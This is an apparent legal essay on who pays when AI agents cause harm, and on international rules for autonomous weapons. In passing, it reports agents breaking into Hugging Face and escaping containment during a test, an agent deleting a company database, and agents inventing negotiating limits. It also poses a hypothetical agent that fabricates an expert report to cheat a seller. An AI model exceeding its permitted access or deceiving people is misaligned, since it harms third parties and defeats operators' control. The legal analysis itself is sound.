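**A working stop** has to cut off the agent's access, since closing the agent's window may leave it running. The agent must not be able to disable the stop, and someone must be on call to use it. How fast the stop has to work depends on the harm. A person woken by an alarm may be quick enough to end a long intrusion, but only an automatic block could have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

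Earlier incidents raise the standard of care because, as the Supreme Court of Iowa noted, they can make a previously unforeseeable risk foreseeable. A deployer whose agent has once used a forbidden connection should find out how and stop similar runs until it has fixed the problem. A careful deployer also keeps a single record of such incidents and ensures that the people who can halt the agent read it, so that a warning like the one OpenAI had in May reaches the staff who deal with the next failure.

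Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find may later help a plaintiff. Two legal rules reduce this problem. A negligent defendant is liable for what it should have known, so refusing to look is a poor defence. American courts also generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness. But that protection does not normally cover an internal report written before the accident, which may be the most damaging document in the case.

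## Which of developer, deployer and user pays, with or without fault

Katko had only one household to sue, because Edward Briney owned the shotgun, wired it to the door and chose where to aim it. An AI agent often involves several parties. A developer trains the model, another company may connect it to tools and run it as a service, and a user may give the instruction that starts the job. Under California's section 1714.46, each of them can argue that the others were at fault, but none can defend itself by blaming the AI.

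A victim who has to prove negligence can lose because everyone took reasonable care, or because someone was careless but the victim cannot prove who. Strict liability solves the first problem. The second is easier to solve if the law specifies in advance who pays, but the older forms of strict liability differ on who that is.

### The employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's tort however carefully it chose and supervised the employee. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposed extending this rule to AI. The AI has no money and the victim can do little to guard against harm, whereas the human or company behind the AI can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. Lior also considers other comparisons, such as with products and animals, and argues that under all of them a human in control has to pay.

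Because software cannot commit a tort, a court or legislature would have to adapt the rule that employers answer for their employees' torts, perhaps by asking whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. That test works fairly well for a break-in but less well for carelessness. An agent may be better than any employee at one task and worse than a trainee at the next, so there is no obvious standard of reasonable care.

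For the employer to be liable, the employee must also have been doing the employer's work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee with a grudge published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues. An AI agent has no activities outside its work, so this limit would seldom protect a deployer. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while working on a test that OpenAI had set them.

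The employer is harder to identify. Lior would hold liable those who control the AI, but a developer, a deployer and a user may each control part of it. Lior borrows the legal scholar Jack Balkin's example of a rabbi who answers for the damage his golem does, but the rabbi has no separate supplier to share the blame with.

Courts have faced a similar problem with workers on loan. In 1946 the House of Lords held a harbour authority liable for an injury caused by a crane driver it had hired out, with his crane, to a firm that loaded ships. The firm told him what to lift, and the contract called him its employee, but the harbour authority had kept control over how he worked the crane. By the same reasoning, a developer that determines how a model does its work might be the employer, and the deployer only the hirer. Liability can also be shared, which suits AI agents better than a search for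 a single employer. In 2005 the Court of Appeal made two firms pay equally after a fitter's mate flooded a factory, because both had been entitled to control his work.

### Tigers, reservoirs and dynamite

Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger generally pays for any injury it causes, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog or horse pays only under narrower conditions, including that he knew about the characteristic that led to the injury. Most American states make a similar distinction.

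An agent that can only read a calendar is more like a dog, and one trained to exploit software is more like a tiger. Knowledge of the danger would work differently, though, because copies of a model behave alike. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but when one copy of a model deletes a database, everyone running that model has reason to worry.

The law on animals makes the keeper pay, not the breeder, which would be an odd rule for AI agents if the developer's training produced the dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear who counts as a model's keeper, because a deployer usually doesn't possess the model and only rents access to it on someone else's computers.

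In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir on land he was using. The water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although only the contractors had been careless. One of the judges, Blackburn, said that a person who collects something dangerous on his land for his own purposes "must keep it in at his peril". Applied to AI, this rule would make a deployer pay even if the developer had made the mistake.

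*Rylands* is very unlikely to cover copied data or stolen passwords, even though OpenAI's agents did escape, in the ordinary sense of the word, from where OpenAI was keeping them. English judges have confined the rule to exceptional dangers that escape from one person's land and damage another's. An inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her case in 1946 because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the rule does not cover personal injury.

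American courts developed *Rylands* into a broader rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Under the third Restatement, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger.

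Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the second condition, that the activity be uncommon, because it takes enormous computing power, so the dispute will be about the first. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will spread as more developers learn to build them. American courts have also generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. That would protect a developer who only supplies a model. The rule is hard to apply to deployers for a different reason, which is that using AI agents is already common even if training a frontier model is not.

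The first condition is also hard to meet. In 1990 Posner, by then a judge, refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. PocketOS could likewise have avoided the deletion by using a more limited access token. Weil's argument is stronger for a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody knows how to prevent.

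*Just Strict Liability* argues for strict liability regardless of the size of the danger. People who delegate to a device that cannot perceive or act as a human would, it argues, give up the ability to exercise real care toward others, and should compensate those the device harms even if delegating was reasonable. Bohlen and Burns made a similar complaint about spring guns. This reasoning makes the deployer pay, since the deployer chose to replace a person. It weakens as machines get better at perceiving, and it is hard to apply to jobs no human ever did.

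### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers. Suppose a beginner misuses the coding skills a model taught him to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general strict liability rule, the developer would pay even though its model had only taught him to code well. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so making them pay for all the harm would encourage them to withhold useful help, such as information about safe doses of a medicine.

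Weil and others answer that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse a particular question, and that no government could price each answer. This argument is a good defence of developers who release general-purpose models. It helps deployers much less, because a company that runs an agent to cut its own costs usually keeps most of the benefit and so has less reason to complain about paying for the harm.

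Supporters of strict liability say that it also limits how much of a dangerous activity people do, which courts seldom examine in negligence cases. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route exposes more pedestrians to danger, but no court will call the detour careless. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the extra danger into account. Weil argues that a decision to release a model whose behaviour nobody can predict likewise falls outside negligence law, because no further precaution was available.

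Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. That ruling answers Weil where the danger is large and obvious, but it does not help with the routine overuse of a fairly safe agent.

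Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, or make the developer disprove it, which would give victims much of the benefit of strict liability within negligence law. Some scholars prefer ordinary negligence because it forces victims' lawyers to uncover internal documents, which inform the public and damage careless companies' reputations. Ramakrishnan accepts that this happens but thinks it unfair to make a victim with a good claim spend more for everyone else's benefit.

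The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make this impossible to prove. Ramakrishnan points out that American judges often relax the requirement. In a 1998 case about a woman who had taken an overdose of a drug on medical advice, the Second Circuit reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. This reasoning could help a victim win against a company that failed to take a precaution that prevents only 40% of incidents.

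Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a defendant could not pay for the disaster it risks. A developer worth less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether it causes one trillion dollars of damage or five, so strict liability gives it no reason to limit the damage to one trillion. Negligence does give it a reason to take extra care, because that care may persuade a jury that it was not at fault.

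In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show the developer's average cost under each choice if it can lose at most its $5 billion. The final column also assumes the court requires the comprehensive programme, as Hand's formula would.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
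|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme. The figures support this only in part. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer under both rules, unless a court applying negligence accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care. The advanced programme then costs the developer $50 million with no liability, $10 million less than the basic one. Under either rule, a developer has no financial incentive to spend $200 million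 to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

Weil has a different answer to this problem, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". A court would add punitive damages to a smaller accident to make up for the larger one that nobody could pay for. Suppose the basic programme also leaves a 50% chance of a lesser accident of the same kind, costing $50 million. The part of the disaster that the developer could not pay for is $195 billion, so the punitive award would be

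1% × $195 billion ÷ 50% = $3.9 billion.

The developer can pay that, and the prospect of paying it makes the comprehensive programme worth buying if the programme cuts the chance of each accident tenfold. But the method works only if small accidents are frequent, because if their chance were below 39%, the award would exceed everything the developer owns. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. And $3.9 billion is 78 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will satisfy the Constitution.

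Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule is enough for dangers this large and calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs. For smaller dangers, it may be best to hold a developer who supplies a general-purpose model liable only for negligence, and to hold whoever runs an agent for profit strictly liable when it injures a stranger. No court has divided liability this way.

### Defective products

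Product liability makes the manufacturer pay, and often the seller too. In the United States, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury or damaged property other than the product itself. The defect can be a flaw in how one item was made, an unsafe design, or a missing warning. Liability for manufacturing flaws is strict, but courts often judge designs and warnings much as they would judge negligence.

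American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in a suit brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. Ramakrishnan points out that even if other courts agree, product liability covers only products that have been sold or distributed. It would not cover a model stolen from its developer or one the developer uses only internally. Hugging Face therefore could not have relied on product liability against OpenAI, whose agents were taking an internal test.

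The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may consider how the product learns after its release. The claimant need not show that anyone was careless.

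Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable first. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, even if someone else built it. So are a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and the maker of a defective component, which could be the underlying model. An importer can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A deployer who only uses an agent as supplied is not liable under the directive.

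Victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, property damage of any amount now counts, whereas the old rules set a minimum. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless people used the data for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent deletes could claim, but the car rental firms that lost their customer records could not, because the directive compensates only human beings.

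A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form that people can understand. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
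- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. It can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may become the most important defence for AI, because a developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed what its model would do. Unlike the autonomy defence, it requires the developer to prove that science could not yet detect the defect, so pointing to the agent's independence is not enough.

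The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier stay under rules from 1985. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published in May, moved the start date one day earlier.

EU countries also had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and most were behind. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany was among the more advanced. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reported that the German parliament first debated a bill on 4 March, with the aim of meeting the deadline.

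A directive binds governments, not companies, so victims in a country that is late in passing its own law cannot rely on the directive against a developer. Judges there must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable at all, and that Finland and Sweden may make the presumption for complex products easier to obtain.

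### The European law that never came

The directive leaves other national claims open, including those based on contract or fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers, and any kind of loss recognised by national law, including financial loss.

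The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October in which socialists and Greens asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But fines under that Act do not compensate victims. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian socialist Brando Benifei discussed how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

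### Taking responsibility off the person in the seat

Britain has gone further for self-driving cars by deciding in advance who answers for them. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. The user must still take over when the car properly signals the need, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For vehicles that need nobody in charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator has its own duties.

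An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or the car was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. It can also refuse or recover some payments if the policyholder altered the software against the policy's terms or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

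This is a better model for AI agents than most of the older rules, because the victim does not have to investigate the software. But it depends on the state registering cars, requiring owners to insure them and approving the self-driving system before use. None of this applies to AI agents, which anyone can start in a few minutes without telling the authorities.

American lawmakers have proposed simpler rules. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The senators' bill would help Hugging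 Face, which could pursue both the operator and the developer, but it would not help someone harmed by a careless agent that did no hacking.

### A purchasing agent that lies

Suppose Marsh, a violin dealer, uses an AI purchasing agent that a shopping company runs on a developer's model. He tells it to buy old violins as cheaply as it can. It finds one that Pike, a retired teacher, has advertised. The agent sends her a report from an expert it has invented, saying the violin is a modern copy. She sells it to Marsh for £500, although it is worth £12,000. Nobody told the agent to lie, and nobody read its messages. Agents in Gervais and Nay's trials invented budget limits while negotiating, so such a lie is plausible.

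Pike's best claim may be in contract law. In England a seller can usually undo a sale she made because of the buyer's false statement, even if the buyer honestly believed it. A court would probably treat the agent's message as Marsh's own, much as the Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, Marsh would also owe damages unless he proved he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, which he had never read. But if Marsh has sold the violin to an innocent customer and gone bankrupt, Pike will need to recover her £11,500 from the shopping company or the developer.

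The table compares her position under each model with what it would be if the shopping company's delivery robot, run by the same agent, had broken her leg while collecting the violin.

| Model | Who pays for the fraud | Who pays for the broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Usually nobody, because the loss is only financial | Whoever failed to take reasonable care |
| Vicarious liability as it stands | Nobody, because no employee committed a tort | Nobody, for the same reason |
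| Vicarious liability adapted to AI | The shopping company, Marsh or both | The shopping company, if a person driving that way would have been careless |
| Dangerous animals | Nobody | The shopping company as keeper, if it knew of the danger |
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | Nobody | Nobody in England |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Nobody | Probably nobody, because care can make such a robot safe |
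| EU product liability | Nobody, because lost money is not covered | The robot's manufacturer, and perhaps the model's developer, if their product was defective |

Existing strict liability rules would not help Pike, because most of them cover bodily injury and damage to physical property. The kind of loss she suffered would be an obstacle even if everyone involved had been careless. Ramakrishnan uses a similar case, in which a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a consumer, to show that existing negligence law can leave nobody liable. Under Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, Pike could sue the developer, because the agent's lie closely resembled a human fraud. The developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

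An adapted form of vicarious liability would be more generous to victims. In 1912 the House of Lords made a law firm pay when its clerk tricked a widow into signing over two cottages to him, although the firm neither knew of the fraud nor profited from it. If the clerk had been software, the widow's loss would have been the same, and the firm would still have put the software in a position to deal with her. Fraud requires a knowing or reckless false statement, so a court would have to look in the agent's records for a substitute for that state of mind, and a note that the agent had made up the expert would be strong evidence.

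The shopping company is a better target for this claim than the developer. It offered the agent for dealing with sellers, earned a fee from the sale and could have made the agent cite only real experts. It could recover what it paid from the developer if the model had a fault the company had not been told about.

### Dividing the bill

More than one party may be liable for the same injury. In England each of them normally owes the victim the full amount, and the one who pays can claim a contribution from the others. A court divides the loss between them as it considers just, given how far each was responsible. The EU directive also makes each liable company owe the victim the full amount. Many American states limit this rule, so some defendants owe only their own share.

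Suppose a court awards a victim $1 million and finds the deployer 50% responsible, the company that supplied the agent 30% and the model's developer 20%. The deployer is bankrupt. If each party is liable for the full amount, the victim can collect all of it from the other two, who would normally end up paying $600,000 and $400,000. If each is liable only for its own share, the victim gets $500,000. The choice of rule determines who bears the risk that a deployer cannot pay, and a developer with a small share of the blame may have the most to lose if each party is liable for the full amount.

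The companies can shift the final cost among themselves by contract. A developer may require a deployer to reimburse it for damages, and a supplier may limit what a user can claim. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. Such terms do not reduce what someone outside the contract can claim, and the EU directive stops companies from contracting out of their liability to the people it protects. But if a large developer shifts the cost onto a small deployer, the developer has less reason to fix the model, even though it is the one able to do so.

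Whether a victim gets paid often depends on insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the directive's new kinds of loss, such as corrupted data and psychological injury. Some insurers, however, are moving to limit cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers find AI hard to price because there are few past claims and one flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim in the same week.

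Legislatures could require insurance for AI agents, as Britain does for cars and nuclear sites. Under British nuclear law, a site's licensed operator must pay for nearly all nuclear damage, whoever was at fault, and must have insurance or other funds to do so. A similar rule could start with agents that control vehicles, move other people's money or run security tests, since these can do serious harm and usually have an identifiable company behind them.

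Compulsory insurance would not by itself help someone like Shambaugh, who did not know whose agent had attacked him. Victims of hit-and-run drivers have the same problem. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Developers could finance a similar fund for AI agents, contributing according to how much customers use their models. The fund would need strict limits on the kinds of loss it covered, because claims about insults or lost files are easier to fabricate than claims about physical injuries.

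## Weapons that select targets with no operator present

Unlike a householder who shoots a thief, a soldier who shoots an enemy soldier usually doesn't have to justify it. The law of war lets members of a country's armed forces kill enemy fighters, even ones who are asleep or walking away, and bars the enemy from prosecuting them for those killings if they are captured. The present-owner rule, under which a device may do whatever a person on the spot could lawfully do, therefore permits much more in war. A sentry could lawfully shoot an enemy patrol on a forest track, so under this rule he could leave a mine there instead.

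The limits on a sentry also apply to the use of a mine. The sentry may not shoot civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, or enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. He may attack a military target even if he expects some civilians to die, unless the harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. He must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and calling off the attack if it turns out to be a school bus. Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precautions. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and countries that never joined it, including the United States, accept that similar rules apply to them.

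These duties are in one way looser than the rule on spring guns. Section 85 of the Restatement makes an owner liable if the gun shoots a harmless visitor, even if the mistake was reasonable. A court judges a commander by what he could reasonably have known when he ordered the attack, so a civilian's death does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

### Mines and booby traps

A landmine is the nearest military equivalent of a spring gun, because somebody sets it and leaves, and the victim sets it off. The main rules on how armies may use mines are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The Protocol defines a mine as a munition on, under or near the ground that explodes through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". An anti-personnel mine is one designed mainly to explode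 when a person comes near or touches it. A booby trap kills or injures unexpectedly when someone disturbs "an apparently harmless object" or does something that seems safe, such as opening a bedroom door.

The Protocol bans aiming these devices at civilians or placing them indiscriminately. It also bans booby traps on the wounded and the dead, graves, medical supplies, food, children's toys and animals. In a town with no current or imminent ground combat, an army may use booby traps only on or near a military target, or with protection for civilians, such as sentries, warnings or fences.

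An anti-personnel mine laid by hand must either be built to self-destruct or lie in a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must always be built to self-destruct. At least 90% must do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines could therefore comply and still leave ten working after that time.

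The Protocol relaxes the fencing rule when soldiers stay near the mine. A mine that throws its fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees can stand unfenced for up to 72 hours, but only if it is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

| Worry | Spring guns | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| The victim sets off the device, whoever he is | The owner may not justify shooting someone he could not have shot in person | Armies may not place devices indiscriminately, and must keep civilians away from long-lasting anti-personnel mines |
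| The victim does not know about it | A notice gives the owner no right to shoot a thief | Armies must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit, but a warning does not make civilians lawful targets |
| Nobody remembers where it is | The owner has no specific duty to keep a record | Armies must record where they put the devices, and share the records after the fighting |
| It outlasts its purpose | In England, knowingly leaving someone else's spring gun in place is a crime | Whoever laid the devices must clear them, or keep them fenced and watched, once active hostilities end |

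The duty to warn is the weakest of these limits, because a commander can often argue that a warning would have told the enemy where the mines were. Edward Briney kept quiet about his shotgun for the same reason. Records and clearance matter far more for mines than for spring guns, because a mine can kill a farmer decades after the army that laid it has left. Holbrook knew where his wires ran and could take them down in the morning.

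### The ban on anti-personnel mines

Many countries thought these limits too weak and negotiated a complete ban, the 1997 Ottawa Convention, outside the CCW. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats this history as a precedent for autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), countries moved from restrictions to a ban because mines that victims set off have indiscriminate effects.

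The Ottawa Convention does not cover a mine that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing who is there, or one designed to explode under a vehicle. It is stricter than the present-owner rule because it bans member states from using anti-personnel mines even where only enemy soldiers will walk, all of whom a sentry could lawfully shoot. The Model Penal Code's rule on deadly devices is stricter in the same way.

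Five countries that border Russia have recently left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave six months' notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. Russia, the United States and China never joined. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, but the convention doesn't provide for suspension, and a member that is at war when its notice of withdrawal expires cannot leave until the war ends. The five countries that left are still bound by Amended Protocol II, so they must either fence any anti-personnel mines they lay or limit how long the mines stay active, and they must record and clear them.

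### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. The ICRC uses a broad definition that covers any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something, such as heat, shape or movement, that matches a general description of a target. It does not need AI. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and a spring gun also fits the definition.

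Since 2012, the US definition has also covered any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. But the US policy that uses this definition excludes mines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The word "identify" may also exclude mines, which react to weight without identifying anything.

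Armies already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. According to the ICRC, a human operator nearly always supervises them and can intervene. An attack in Libya in March 2020 may have been an exception. A UN panel, in a passage quoted by the campaign group Article 36, reported that Kargu-2 drones and other weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. The passage does not make clear whether any drone was choosing its own targets when it hit someone.

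Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the ICRC's definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The boundary matters because an officer who approves a suggested target every twenty seconds may exercise very little judgement despite being present, like a user who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them.

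### How much control a person must keep

Unlike a soldier with a rifle, who decides about one person at a time, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom it will strike, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A careful officer may be able to do this for a drone that hunts tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes. If the drone hunts for three days, refugees may arrive on the second day, and the officer has to allow for that before launching it.

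The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against certain targets, within limits of time, area and scale, and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

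The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on how quickly a person's status can change. A tank remains a military target for as long as anyone can use it, but a soldier becomes protected when he surrenders, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been a fighter. Better machines would weaken this argument, because they might recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened young soldier does and, like security robots, can risk waiting. But the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines deciding who dies, and greater accuracy would not answer that objection.

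Ninety-eight states support binding rules, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, issued during the November 2026 conference. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. It already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a ban could rule out weapons that hit fewer civilians than those they would replace. This is a reasonable objection to a total ban, but not to most of what the ICRC proposes, since the ICRC would still permit autonomous weapons against missiles and warships. The objection also depends on commanders agreeing about what existing law requires when a machine picks the target.

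The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Some human-supervised systems, such as guns defending a ship against a sudden missile barrage, are exempt from review. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use all these weapons "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

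The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse weapons that an operator supervises with unsupervised ones.

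### The talks in Geneva

In 2023 the members of the CCW asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

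According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An AFP story carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), put the number of countries at nearly 130 and called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiations.

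The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, delegates repeated that deadline as the conference approached. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act immediately to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

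The proposal failed, and the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take the conduct of war beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

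Two more years of talks could produce a treaty, but the agreement doesn't require one. Countries that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. That would probably produce a stronger treaty, but one that some of the countries most likely to build the weapons would not join.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose an air force sends a drone to destroy enemy supply trucks along thirty miles of road. The drone's software mistakes a convoy of aid lorries for the trucks, and the attack kills eleven drivers. Their families might blame the operator who launched the drone, the commander who ordered the mission, the state or the manufacturer.

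Prosecutors could charge the operator or the commander with a war crime only if they could prove a guilty state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker meant to do it. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which would make it easier to convict a commander who had read reports of the drone confusing lorries and trucks and sent it anyway. Like Baker, the shopkeeper who knew that her robot sometimes rammed people, he would have known of the risk. A commander can also be guilty because he failed to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

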